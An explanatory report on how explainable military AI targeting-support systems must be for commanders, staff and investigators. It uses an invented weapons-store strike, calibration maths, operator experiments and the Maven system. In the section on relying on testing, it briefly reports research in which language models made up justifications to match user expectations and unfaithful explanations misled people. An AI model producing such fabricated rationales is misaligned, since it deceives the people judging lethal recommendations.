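# Measuring whether military AI is explainable enough for commanders, staff and investigators

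## What is explainability in military AI, and who needs it?

Explainability in military AI is the degree to which a given person can learn how and why a system produced an output. Outputs range from a label on a drone image to a recommendation to strike a building. Armed forces and governments say such systems should be explainable, traceable or understandable, but they have no agreed measure of how much explanation is enough. The amount needed depends a good deal on who wants the explanation and how much time that person has.

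The difficulty comes mostly from machine learning. Software has helped officers make decisions since the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the early programs relied heavily on intricate decision trees, which are chains of questions with a recommendation at the end of each branch. An engineer could trace the branch that led to any given recommendation. A machine-learning system works out its own rules from examples, and in a large neural network those rules take the form of millions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Such a system is often called a "black box". According to *What you need to know about artificial intelligence in armed conflict*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), even someone who knows the inputs may find it very hard to explain afterwards why the system produced a particular output.

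A black box can also give the right answer for a bad reason. In a case from 2017, an image-recognition system had learned to identify pictures of horses by a copyright tag on them. Testing it on more pictures from the same collection would not have revealed the fault. A targeting system with a similar fault could pass its trials and then fail in the field. A good explanation is one of the few ways to catch such a fault beforehand.

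### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends or ranks options, while a person decides. The ICRC gives the example of an image-recognition system that analyses drone footage and other intelligence to recommend targets. Such systems are already in use. According to press reports cited by Wood and colleagues, Israel's Gospel processes drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data to find buildings, tunnels and other infrastructure to attack. Its companion, Lavender, gives individuals a risk score based on signs such as calling patterns and frequent changes of address. Israel says that a human operator must approve any lethal or destructive action based on Gospel's output, and has likened the software to a glorified Excel sheet.

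The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines autonomous weapon systems as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. A person activates the weapon, but no one needs to approve the attack when it happens. Sensor readings that fit a general target profile, such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle, trigger the force. The definition does not require AI. It covers mines, certain loitering munitions (which wait over an area until they find a target) and some close-in systems that shoot down incoming missiles. In November 2026 states agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on these weapons, but without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

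For explainability, decision-support systems and autonomous weapons differ mainly in when an explanation can be useful. A person using a decision-support system can read an explanation of its output and change course before force is used. With an autonomous weapon, the person has to understand beforehand what will set it off and where, because any explanation of a particular strike will probably come too late to stop it. People bear the legal duty in both cases. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, binds human commanders and combatants, and in the ICRC's view they must themselves determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or execute are lawful.

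Wood and colleagues want writers to specify whether a system advises, recommends or executes, but some weapons move between these roles. They describe a module made by the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones that lets a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut the link to its operator. The drone is remotely controlled at launch and may be autonomous a few minutes later.

### An invented example: the weapons store

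In this invented case, a decision-support system reviews drone footage and marks a building as a weapons store, with a score of 0.87. The headquarters staff have forty minutes to examine the recommendation before passing it on. The field commander then has four minutes to decide whether to strike. Two years after the strike, investigators arrive to find out what happened and who was responsible.

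A score of 0.87 can safely be read as an 87% chance that the building holds weapons only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that about eighty-seven of every hundred buildings it scores at 0.87 turn out to be weapons stores. A badly calibrated system can produce the same score when it is right half the time. Even a perfectly calibrated score does not show why the system marked this building, because it measures confidence in the output and not how well anyone can explain it.

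### Explainability, interpretability, transparency and traceability

Explainability depends on both the system and the person trying to understand it. An engineer who built a detector may be able to learn why it marked a particular building, while a commander with the same output and only four minutes to examine it cannot.

Interpretability is the degree to which someone can understand a model's own workings directly, without a separate explanation tool. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) call such a model "self-interpretable" in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and include decision trees among their examples. People can't read a deep neural network in this way, so engineers add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the fact. For the weapons store, this might be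 a heat map meant to show which parts of the drone image contributed most to the score. Scoring parts of the input like this is called feature attribution. The heat map may not match what the network actually computed.

Some researchers hold that making a model interpretable reduces its accuracy. Phillips and colleagues note that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes this and, for high-stakes decisions, would avoid a black box unless its builders can prove that no interpretable model is as accurate.

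Transparency is the disclosure of relevant information about a system, including its data, design and limits. A manufacturer could hand over the complete training data, the test results and every weight in the network, and the commander would still not know why the system picked a particular building. A transparent system may also be inaccurate or insecure, as NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) points out, although faults are harder to find in an opaque one.

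Traceability is the ability to follow data, versions, outputs and human actions through records that people or machines made at the time. For the weapons store, the records would show which version of the software ran, which footage went in, when the score appeared and who approved the strike. These records matter even more because some machine-learning systems, as the ICRC notes, keep learning while in use. Unless someone saved a copy, the model that produced the 0.87 may no longer exist when investigators look for it. A traceable system can still be a black box, because the log shows that the score was 0.87 at a certain minute but not why the system produced it.

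Other bodies define these terms differently. NIST uses transparency for "what happened", explainability for "how" and interpretability for "why", so "interpretability" in a document that follows NIST may mean much the same as "explainability" in another.

### Explaining the system and explaining one output

Someone who asks for an explanation may want to know how the system works in general or why it produced a particular output. Phillips and colleagues separate explanations of a system's process, which covers its design, data and documentation, from explanations of its output. They also distinguish global explanations, which describe a model's behaviour across all inputs, from local ones, which cover a single decision or a small group of decisions.

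Their simplest illustration is logistic regression, a statistical model that adds up weighted evidence and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose that the weapons-store detector were as simple as that, with these invented weights. Every building starts at −2.0. Heavy trucks at night add 2.4, a guarded gate adds 1.5, and signs that people live there subtract 3.0. The model converts the total $z$ into a score with the formula

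$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The list of weights is a global explanation, since it holds for every building the system will ever examine. A local explanation applies those weights to the facts about this building. The system detected trucks and a guarded gate and no signs of residence, so $z = -2.0 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 1.9$, which gives a score of 0.87. Without the trucks, the score would be 0.38. The recommendation therefore rests largely on the trucks, and someone with forty minutes would do well to find out whose they were. The weights also show what could overturn the result. If the cameras had picked up signs of residence, the score would have been 0.25.

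A real image detector would be far more complicated than this. Nobody could read its weights off a list, so a post-hoc tool would have to estimate something like them from outside, for instance by altering the input and watching how the score changes.

A local explanation gives the reasons for one output but does not show how the system behaves elsewhere. An explanation of the weapons store, for example, does not show how often the system mistakes grain warehouses for ammunition depots, or whether it works in fog. Phillips and colleagues cover this kind of information under a separate principle, "knowledge limits", under which a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its output. In their example, a bird classifier should report that it finds no bird when given a photograph of an apple, and that the image is too poor to name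 the species when given a blurry photograph of a bird.

### Levels of command

Military doctrine divides war into three levels. At the tactical level, units fight battles and engagements, according to American joint doctrine quoted by The Lightning Press, a publisher of military reference books. The strategic level concerns a country's political aims and national interests. The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 1-2* (1997) describes the operational level as the link between tactics and strategy. This is the level of the campaign, where commanders arrange many tactical actions to serve one strategic aim. An American army course text, *Distinctions Between the Levels of War*, says that nobody can draw a precise line between the levels.

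The field commander in the invented example acts at the tactical level, since the decision concerns one building and one strike. "Operational staff" means the headquarters analysts, targeting officers, planners and legal advisers who prepare and check recommendations, whatever level they work at. Some work in tactical headquarters, but many work at the operational level, where joint force commanders and their staff plan, conduct and sustain operations, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Joint Operations Doctrine* (2014). People at the strategic level rarely see individual recommendations. If they decide whether to field the system and under what rules, they mainly need explanations of how it works in general. Investigators may come from inside or outside the armed forces and need not belong to any of these levels.

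### Three people, three questions

Commanders need to decide whether to act now on an AI system's recommendation. Their staff need to know whether the evidence supports it and what might show that it is wrong. Investigators need to establish what the system produced, what the people involved knew, and how they used the output.

One explanation is unlikely to serve all of them. Phillips and colleagues use the American weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" as an example of an explanation that needs little detail. The alert omits the reasons for the warning, and its brevity helps a wide audience understand it and move quickly. An engineer debugging a system needs a long technical account and time to read it. Something close to the tornado alert would suit the commander, who has only four minutes, but acting on a false alarm could kill people by mistake, whereas a family that shelters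 from a tornado that never comes loses only an hour.

In civilian systems too, a developer, a subject specialist and a person affected by the outcome will ask different questions about the same system. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, warns that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post-hoc account automatically meets the recipient's need. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) start from the application and classify what it requires of an explanation by source, depth and scope. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) observes that earlier work mostly sorted users by role, and argues that their expertise directly shapes the explanation they require. Job titles are therefore only a rough guide to what a person needs, since two targeting officers may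 need different explanations if only one of them knows statistics.

### Property, metric and threshold

Discussions of whether an explanation is "good enough" tend to run together a property, a metric and a threshold.

A property is a quality that an explanation can have to a greater or lesser degree. One property is fidelity, which is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model did. Phillips and colleagues call this explanation accuracy and distinguish it from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's answer was right. For example, the network might correctly identify the building as a weapons store by reacting to a caption in the corner of the footage, while the heat map highlights the trucks. The decision would be correct even though the explanation was false. Another property is how well the intended reader understands the explanation. This can conflict with fidelity,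 because a full account of the network's computation would be useless to the commander, and a one-line summary leaves most of the computation out.

A metric turns a property into a number. To score the fidelity of heat maps, a tester might blank out the highlighted part of each image and check whether the system's score falls as it should. If it falls for 80 of 100 test images, the heat maps score 0.80 on that test. This figure is unrelated to the 0.87 on the commander's screen, although both lie between 0 and 1 and might appear in the same briefing. A different test of fidelity could give the same heat maps a different score. When Phillips and colleagues wrote in 2021, standard metrics already existed for decision accuracy, but researchers were still developing them for explanation accuracy.

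A sufficiency threshold is the minimum result on a metric that makes an explanation good enough for a stated user and task. The masking test cannot set this threshold. NIST advises using human judgment to choose both the metrics and "the precise threshold values". In the invented case, somebody would have to decide, well before the four minutes begin, whether heat maps that score 0.80 are good enough for a commander about to order a strike. The same person might reasonably accept 0.60 for an analyst who only wants to know which footage to watch first.

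## What must a field commander be able to understand?

A field commander looking at the weapons store has four minutes to order the strike, refuse it, or wait and ask for more information. An explanation is useful only if it could change that decision. If dust is blowing outside, learning that nobody has ever tested the system in dust might change it, but a description of the neural network's layers almost certainly couldn't.

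### What the decision calls for

A commander must first understand what the system's output means. "Weapons store, 0.87" gives a building a label and a score. It doesn't recommend a strike, and the score doesn't account for who else is in the building or how far the blast would reach. An officer who reads 0.87 as the chance that the strike will go well has badly misread it.

The officer also needs to know how sure the system is and whether anyone has tested it in conditions like today's. It helps to know what would change the answer. In the simple version of the detector, the score drops from 0.87 to 0.38 without the trucks, which matters if the officer knows that the grain mill next door runs trucks at night. There may also be alternatives to an immediate strike, such as watching the building for another two hours.

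*Case Study*, a British training card produced in collaboration with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a government research body, arrives at a similar list through a hypothetical strike. A commander launches the strike urgently on a system's recommendation, but the data on civilian movements turns out to be flawed, and the strike causes excessive casualties without achieving its aim. The card recommends a system that highlights uncertainties, gives a clear rationale, quantifies the risks and presents other courses of action. If the system had stressed the limits of its civilian data, the commander might have reconsidered. The card is meant to start discussions and reports no tests of such a display.

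For the weapons store, all of this would fit into a few lines: "Probable weapons store, 0.87, mainly because of heavy trucks at night. Without the trucks, 0.38. Tested in clear weather only; dust reported now. Occupants unknown. Could watch for two more hours." Most people could read that in about ten seconds. The message leaves out how the network computes its score, which the commander could not check in the time available.

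### Calibration

Testers check whether a system is well calibrated by collecting past recommendations that scored close to 0.87 and counting how many were right. If only 60 in every 100 were right, instead of about 87, the system is overconfident, and a commander who trusts the score will strike many wrong buildings. Even if the system is well calibrated, about 13 of every 100 buildings with that score hold no weapons, and no one can tell from the score which ones they are.

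A hundred cases is a rather small test. The standard deviation of the result is $\sqrt{0.87 \times 0.13 / 100} \approx 0.034$, so a perfectly calibrated system's score will usually vary by luck between 80% and 94%. With 1,000 cases the range narrows to roughly 85% to 89%, but armed forces may have trouble finding that many confirmed cases. Enemies try to conceal their most valuable capabilities, which are often rare, as Probasco, Burtell and colleagues point out in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (2024), a paper on AI decision support for commanders.

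Testers usually repeat the check for several bands of scores and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands that contain more recommendations. The result is the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert a_b - c_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of recommendations in band $b$, $N$ is the total number, $a_b$ is the share of recommendations in the band that were right, and $c_b$ is the band's average score. Suppose a trial produces 400 recommendations. The system scores 200 near 0.95, of which 180 are right, 100 near 0.87, of which 87 are right, and 100 near 0.60, of which 40 are right. The gaps are 0.05, 0 and 0.20, and the error is 0.075. An officer who relies on a score of 0.60 from this system would overestimate the chance that the recommendation is right by 20 percentage points, even though the overall error looks respectable.

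An average across different conditions can mislead in the same way. Suppose that 80 of the hundred buildings scored near 0.87 came from clear days, and the system was right about 76 of them. The other 20 came from dusty days, and it was right about 11. The total is still 87, but in dust the system was right only 55% of the time at the same score, little better than a coin toss.

This complicates proposals that tie confidence scores to actions. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) suggests that services and allies should agree on what each level of confidence permits. High confidence could permit immediate action, medium confidence could require human review, and low confidence could require the unit to collect more intelligence. NATO officials cited by Kreps say that member states currently apply different confidence thresholds, so two allies may act differently on the same data. Kreps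 also expects common thresholds to help units adapt to degraded conditions. For that to work, someone would have to decide which actions a score of 0.87 permits in dusty conditions.

The wording around a number also matters. Probasco and colleagues prefer saying that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators to saying "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", because the first leaves the reader to judge whether the present case is similar. For the weapons store, that would mean telling the commander that 87 of the last 100 buildings with this score held weapons, and that most of the footage came from clear days.

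### The agent transparency model

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), published by the US Army Research Laboratory, is a prominent attempt to set out what an operator should be able to see. Its "agents" are robots or programs that pursue goals with some independence. It defines "transparency" as how well an interface helps an operator understand the agent's intentions, performance, plans and reasoning, which is closer to explainability than to the disclosure of data and design.

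Their model borrows from Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is there, comprehends what it means and projects what will happen next. Each stage has a counterpart in what the agent should display:

- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. For the weapons store, the display would name the building and the proposed strike.
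- Level 2 covers the agent's reasoning and the constraints it took into account, such as the trucks, the guarded gate and any limit on which weapons are available.
- Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, including likely consequences, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those predictions.

In Endsley's theory, each stage builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate pieces of information, so a designer can leave one out. They suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, without the reasoning. That would suit a commander with four minutes, but it would also remove the line about the trucks, which is the commander's best chance of noticing that they belong to the mill. The main experiments on the model never tested giving operators only the action and the outcome.

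The 2014 model has no separate levels for tested limits or alternatives. But Chen and colleagues do want interfaces to let operators compare several solutions, and *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) revises the model to group an agent's limitations with its projections.

Chen and colleagues want operators to accept an agent's suggestions when it is right and override them when it is wrong. They do not expect transparency to make people trust the agent more, since a clear view of an unreliable agent should make people trust it less.

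### Experiments with operators

The model's best-known support comes from an experiment in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), by Mercado and colleagues. College students directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through a computer interface, and an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup for every mission. Each student completed eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels. In three of every eight missions, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Performance and trust rose with each added level, but response time and workload did not.

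*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* summarises a repeat of the experiment by Stowers and colleagues, who altered the interface slightly and displayed uncertainty separately from the other projections. Students again performed best with the most information, and their workload did not rise, but this time they took significantly longer to respond. In an earlier study by Helldin and colleagues, people classified targets more accurately when they could see how accurate and how uncertain the sensors were, but they decided more slowly and reported a higher workload.

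Uncertainty information did not always help. Selkowitz and colleagues had participants watch a virtual environment for threats while monitoring a robotic mule that carried an infantry squad's supplies. Adding the robot's projections to the display helped participants understand its reasoning and predict its actions, but also adding its uncertainty brought no further benefit. Workload stayed about the same across the displays.

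*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) probably describes the most useful experiment for commanders, because it measured how often people accepted bad advice. Sixty participants, with an average age of 21, each guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching for hostile targets and answering messages from headquarters. A program called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. Participants could catch the wrong ones by paying attention to the messages from headquarters.

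Twenty participants saw only the recommended route. Another twenty also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead. The remaining twenty saw the reason and the age of the information behind it, such as one hour.

| What RoboLeader displayed | Wrong suggestions accepted, of 6 | Correct decisions, of 18 | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 14.10 | 7.64 seconds |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 15.70 | 7.51 seconds |
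| Recommendation, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 14.70 | 8.14 seconds |

Participants accepted about two-thirds fewer wrong suggestions when RoboLeader gave a short reason. Adding the age of the information undid most of that gain. Wright and colleagues suspect that the extra detail was ambiguous. For example, a participant who reads that a fog report is an hour old has to guess whether the fog has lifted. The differences in decision time and workload were not statistically significant. Participants who saw only the reason made the fewest mistakes but gave RoboLeader the lowest average trust rating.

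In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues gave participants information about the suggested route that those in the first had lacked. The reasons then had little effect on how often people accepted bad suggestions. Perhaps a reason helps most when the person has few other facts to check the advice against, as is often the case for a commander.

These results leave many questions unanswered. Most of the known participants were students or members of the public near a university, and choosing the wrong route put no lives at risk. The researchers also decided what the agents displayed, so participants did not face a heat map that misrepresents what a neural network computed. The wider evidence is mixed. Earlier narrative reviews were fairly favourable to transparency, but Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis of ten studies did not support the conclusion that it improves task performance on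 average.

### Time pressure

Wright's participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, after which the simulation paused until they decided, as a real strike would not. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* reports a more direct test of time pressure, in which participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Fuller information improved accuracy overall but did not offset the harm from the shorter deadline.

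Reading time is part of the problem. At 200 words a minute, a 400-word account of the weapons-store model would take up two of the commander's four minutes. The commander could otherwise spend those two minutes asking the staff whose trucks they were. Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with the amount of information on the screen, and suggested that the machine could reduce the operator's workload by doing complex calculations, such as the chance of success.

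The convoy experiment suggests that detail can also do harm after the commander has read it, because a fact may be worse than no fact if nobody knows how to use it. The commander's screen should show "Last footage six hours old" only if the commander has been trained in what to do about it. Otherwise the staff should deal with it beforehand and tell the commander what needs to be done, for instance that someone needs to look at the building again before a strike.

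### Relying on testing and training instead

There is a serious case for giving commanders no explanation of individual outputs. Officers already rely on radars and missile seekers whose signal processing they couldn't explain. They do so because engineers have tested the equipment and training has taught them where it works and where it doesn't. If trials have established that a detector is right 87% of the time in certain conditions, a commander can act on that record when conditions are the same. An explanation takes time to read and may be false. False explanations are a particular worry with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which such models made up justifications to fit what the user expected, and other research in which unfaithful explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

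The safeguards Probasco and colleagues recommend all concern people and organisations, though they do not argue against explanations. Commanders would set criteria for when a unit may use a system, and would withdraw it if conditions changed. Operators would study and practise with the system, and might have to pass an examination to use it for lethal decisions. Leaders would keep checking that the whole unit can carry out a commander's intent with it.

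A system's test results apply only to conditions like those in the test. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. If developers trained it on pictures of Houston, it might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape is different. In 2020, models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail as the pandemic changed people's habits. Operators cannot always tell when a system is getting worse. Conditions are hard to keep constant in war, particularly when an enemy is trying to deceive the sensors.

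Training can have the same gap. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a warship with the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 civilians. Kreps recounts that investigators concluded the system had worked as designed and its operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress. Kreps links the failure to poor preparation for degraded conditions.

An explanation won't necessarily fill that gap, because the method that produces it may fail in the same unfamiliar conditions as the detector. A heat map of a dusty image can look just as convincing as a heat map of a clear one. A plain warning that the tests didn't cover today's conditions would help more, and the staff can often work that out before the commander's four minutes begin.

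Still, some mistakes have nothing to do with test conditions. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the agent was wrong when it lacked a piece of intelligence or information about what the commander wanted. More thorough testing would not have supplied either. A person who can see the reasons for a plan may notice what they leave out. Commanders should therefore probably rely mainly on testing, with a one-line reason to help them catch cases in which they have information that the system lacks.

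### Procedures for a ninety-second decision

A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes a commander with even less time. An ally's AI system recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. Allied intelligence staff whom the commander has never met spent sixteen hours studying the target's pattern of life. With no written procedure, the commander improvises, asks whether Australian or allied standards apply, and authorises a strike that turns out well. The article attributes this outcome to luck. It argues that published Australian doctrine does not yet set the standard for such a decision, and it offers five procedures that units could adapt in the meantime.

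One option is a spoken call and response in which the operator states the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's identifier and any warning about where the data came from, and the commander acknowledges each item by name before authorising anything. In a shorter version for urgent strikes, the commander would sign a checklist of the same four items.

A "bias flag" would mark recommendations from a model whose training data is suspect because its origin is unknown, a partner supplied it, or the model was recently updated. The flag would change what the unit must document and when it must hold a review, but it would not stop the strike. Another rule would require a second authorized person to approve any strike that exceeds a set level of risk to civilians or that a partner's system has recommended. Each unit would set the threshold, the second person's rank and the longest delay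 it could accept.

The legal officer would have a script of five questions:

1. Can the unit identify the target as lawful from evidence that doesn't depend on the AI?
2. Is the expected civilian harm still proportionate?
3. Where did the data come from, and which warnings apply?
4. Do Australian rules of engagement permit the strike, whatever standard the partner built into the tool?
5. What would the officer ask with ten more seconds?

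Finally, the unit would review AI-derived strikes afterwards and record the model, its confidence, the evidence used to verify the target and any warning about the training data.

These procedures meet some of the commander's needs better than others. The call and response makes the recommendation and the score hard to miss, but a commander who repeats "point nine four" aloud still doesn't know whether the system is calibrated. The flag for a recently updated model is a partial check on tested limits, since an update can invalidate old test results. None of the four spoken items is a reason for the recommendation, and the article's procedures don't include alternatives to it. They rely more on evidence from outside the system, which is sensible when no one in the room can see how an ally's model works.

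The article reports no trials of the procedures and invites units to try one before their next exercise. Time would be an obvious thing to measure, since the legal officer has thirty seconds to ask five questions and hear the answers, or six seconds for each question and its answer.

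## What must operational staff be able to check?

The headquarters staff have forty minutes to review the target nomination, which is a proposal to attack the weapons store. They can reject it, ask for more intelligence or send it to the commander with a recommendation. The commander has only four minutes and can't repeat their work, so any mistake the staff miss will probably go unnoticed.

Operational staff therefore need an explanation they can check. "Mainly because of heavy trucks at night" may be enough for the commander, but the staff must be able to open the footage and look at the trucks.

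### From detection to the commander

Armed forces divide this work differently, and some of it happens in parallel. A typical nomination goes through detection, source fusion, identification, a collateral damage estimate, legal advice and submission to the commander.

At detection, the system marks the building in drone footage and scores it 0.87. The analyst needs to know when the drone recorded the footage, what the weather was like and which version of the model produced the score. If the previous version gave the same footage 0.55 and engineers installed a new one on Tuesday, the score rose because the software changed. The analyst also needs to know what the drone could not have recorded. The score depends partly on the absence of any signs that people live in the building. That might mean the drone filmed for two days and recorded nobody, or that it flew over once at three in the morning,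 and software that treats both cases as a zero will give 0.87 either way.

Fusion combines the detection with other intelligence, such as intercepted calls and informants' reports. The analyst mostly has to check whether the sources are independent. Say the staff start at even odds, and two informants each send a report that is four times as likely if the building holds weapons as if it doesn't. If the informants have never met, the odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. If the second is only repeating what the first told him, the odds should be only 4 to 1, or 0.80. Software that can't trace the reports to their origin will produce 0.94 in either case. A fused score can also hide disagreement between sources, so the analyst needs to see any report that contradicts the conclusion, along with its date.

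At identification, a targeting officer decides whether the building's label is correct and whether the building is a lawful target. The officer has to separate evidence from assumption. The footage shows trucks, but nobody has seen what they carry, and they could just as well be serving the grain mill next door. Forty minutes may be long enough to follow one truck back through the recorded footage. The officer should also check the list of protected sites and the date of its last update, because a clinic that opened last month may be missing. Targeting experts quoted in a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV suggest having software compare targets with public websites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review.

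The collateral damage estimate forecasts the harm to civilians and their property from a particular weapon at a particular aim point and time. The targeting officer must be able to see where the count of nearby civilians came from and which hours it covers. If someone later changes the weapon or moves the strike from midnight to noon, the estimate no longer applies.

The legal adviser then has time to work through questions like the five in The Cove's script, and to check whether a smaller weapon or a different hour would spare civilians.

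Finally, the staff condense everything into the few lines that the commander will read. Doubts tend to get lost on the way. A doubt that the analyst raises at detection passes through five hand-offs, and if each one loses a tenth of the doubts it receives, only 59% will reach the commander. The staff should be able to compare the final lines with the analyst's original notes and see what is missing.

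### Proportionality

The legal adviser's hardest question is usually whether the attack would be proportionate. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits an attack if the attacker should expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Lawyers judge this by what the commander could reasonably have known beforehand. The treaty does not define "excessive", and there is no common unit for measuring civilian lives against military advantage.

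The 0.87 helps the adviser judge only whether the strike would destroy any weapons at all. The value of destroying them depends on the commander's plan. A weapons store may matter a great deal the day before an enemy offensive and hardly at all once the unit it supplied has withdrawn. The harm depends on who is nearby, which weapon the force uses and what follows from the damage. For example, the town may run out of flour if the blast wrecks the mill.

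A developer could combine all of this into a single number, but would have to decide how much weight to give harm relative to advantage. On an invented scale, attacking building A has an advantage of 8 and a harm of 5, while attacking building B has an advantage of 3 and a harm of 1. If the software subtracts harm from advantage, A scores 3 and B scores 2, so A ranks first. If it counts harm double, A scores −2 and B scores 1, so B ranks first. Whoever set that weight made a moral and legal judgment that the adviser can't see on the screen.

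Another problem with a ranked list is that it compares attacks with one another, whereas the law requires a judgment about each attack. Every building on the list, including the first, might be an unlawful target.

Averages can mislead too. An estimate of four civilian deaths might mean that four people are almost certainly in the building, or that there is a one-in-ten chance that forty people are there for a meeting. In the second case, watching for another hour could show whether they are there.

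Some legal scholars think programmers may eventually be able to set proportionality criteria in advance, such as a cautious limit on expected civilian harm. Such a limit could screen out the worst nominations, but a strike below it may still be unlawful, since even two deaths can be excessive when the military advantage is trivial. Software can help more with the facts behind the judgment, for instance by counting people near a building at each hour or comparing the blast of two weapons. The adviser needs those figures separately, with their ranges and sources, and needs someone who knows the plan to describe the military advantage in words.

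### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to find targets and plan strikes, covers several of these steps in one program. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. Google, the first contractor, did not renew its contract after employees protested, and the data company Palantir later became the main contractor.

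Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes Maven based on Palantir's public demonstrations. Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. On screen, yellow boxes mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. The AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes a weapons platform and a munition for each target. Users can also query Maven in ordinary language. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude handled these queries, but the Pentagon was looking for a replacement after a dispute over fully automated strikes and surveillance.

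Maven is spreading quickly. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (quoted in Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). A senior official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (quoted in Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Tom's Hardware gave a much lower figure in March, of more than 20,000 active users, perhaps because it counted only regular users.

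A yellow box only means that the software has detected something. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 strike near the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was in deciding who was inside.

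Staff may also stop checking. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. This is an account of one soldier, but *PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people also tended to trust a system's recommendations despite signs from outside the system that it was wrong.

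Speed is easier to document than accuracy. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, finds no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia.

### How much time is there for each nomination?

Harper quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that Maven helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. That is about 342 a day. Newsmax reports a similar outside estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, which found that the campaign settled into 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

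If a single team reviewed those 342 targets one after another, day and night, it would have 4.2 minutes for each. With more teams, each target could get more time. Little's law, from queueing theory, gives the number of reviews that must be under way at any moment:

$$L = \lambda W$$

Here $\lambda$ is the rate at which nominations arrive and $W$ is the time each review takes. At 342 nominations a day and forty minutes per review, $L = 342 \times 40 / 1440 = 9.5$. The table repeats this calculation for other reported figures, which count different things.

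| Reported figure | What it counts | Source | Time each, with one team | Reviews under way at once, at 40 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck | Harper | 4.2 minutes | 9.5 |
| 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Targets processed | Tom's Hardware | 1.4 minutes | 28 |
| 5,000 a day | Targets Maven can process with language models | GZERO Media | 17 seconds | 139 |
| 1,000 an hour | Recommendations Maven can generate | Tom's Hardware | 3.6 seconds | 667 |

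The calculation assumes that nominations arrive evenly and that each gets one fresh review. It also counts only the targets struck, although staff also spend time on nominations they reject. If they rejected one nomination for each one they approved, about 19 reviews would have to be under way at once. But planners may have prepared many of the targets in Iran long before the war. Those targets could have had days of review, leaving staff mainly to check whether anything had changed since. The number of people who reviewed nominations isn't public, so the 4.2 minutes doesn't show that anyone hurried.

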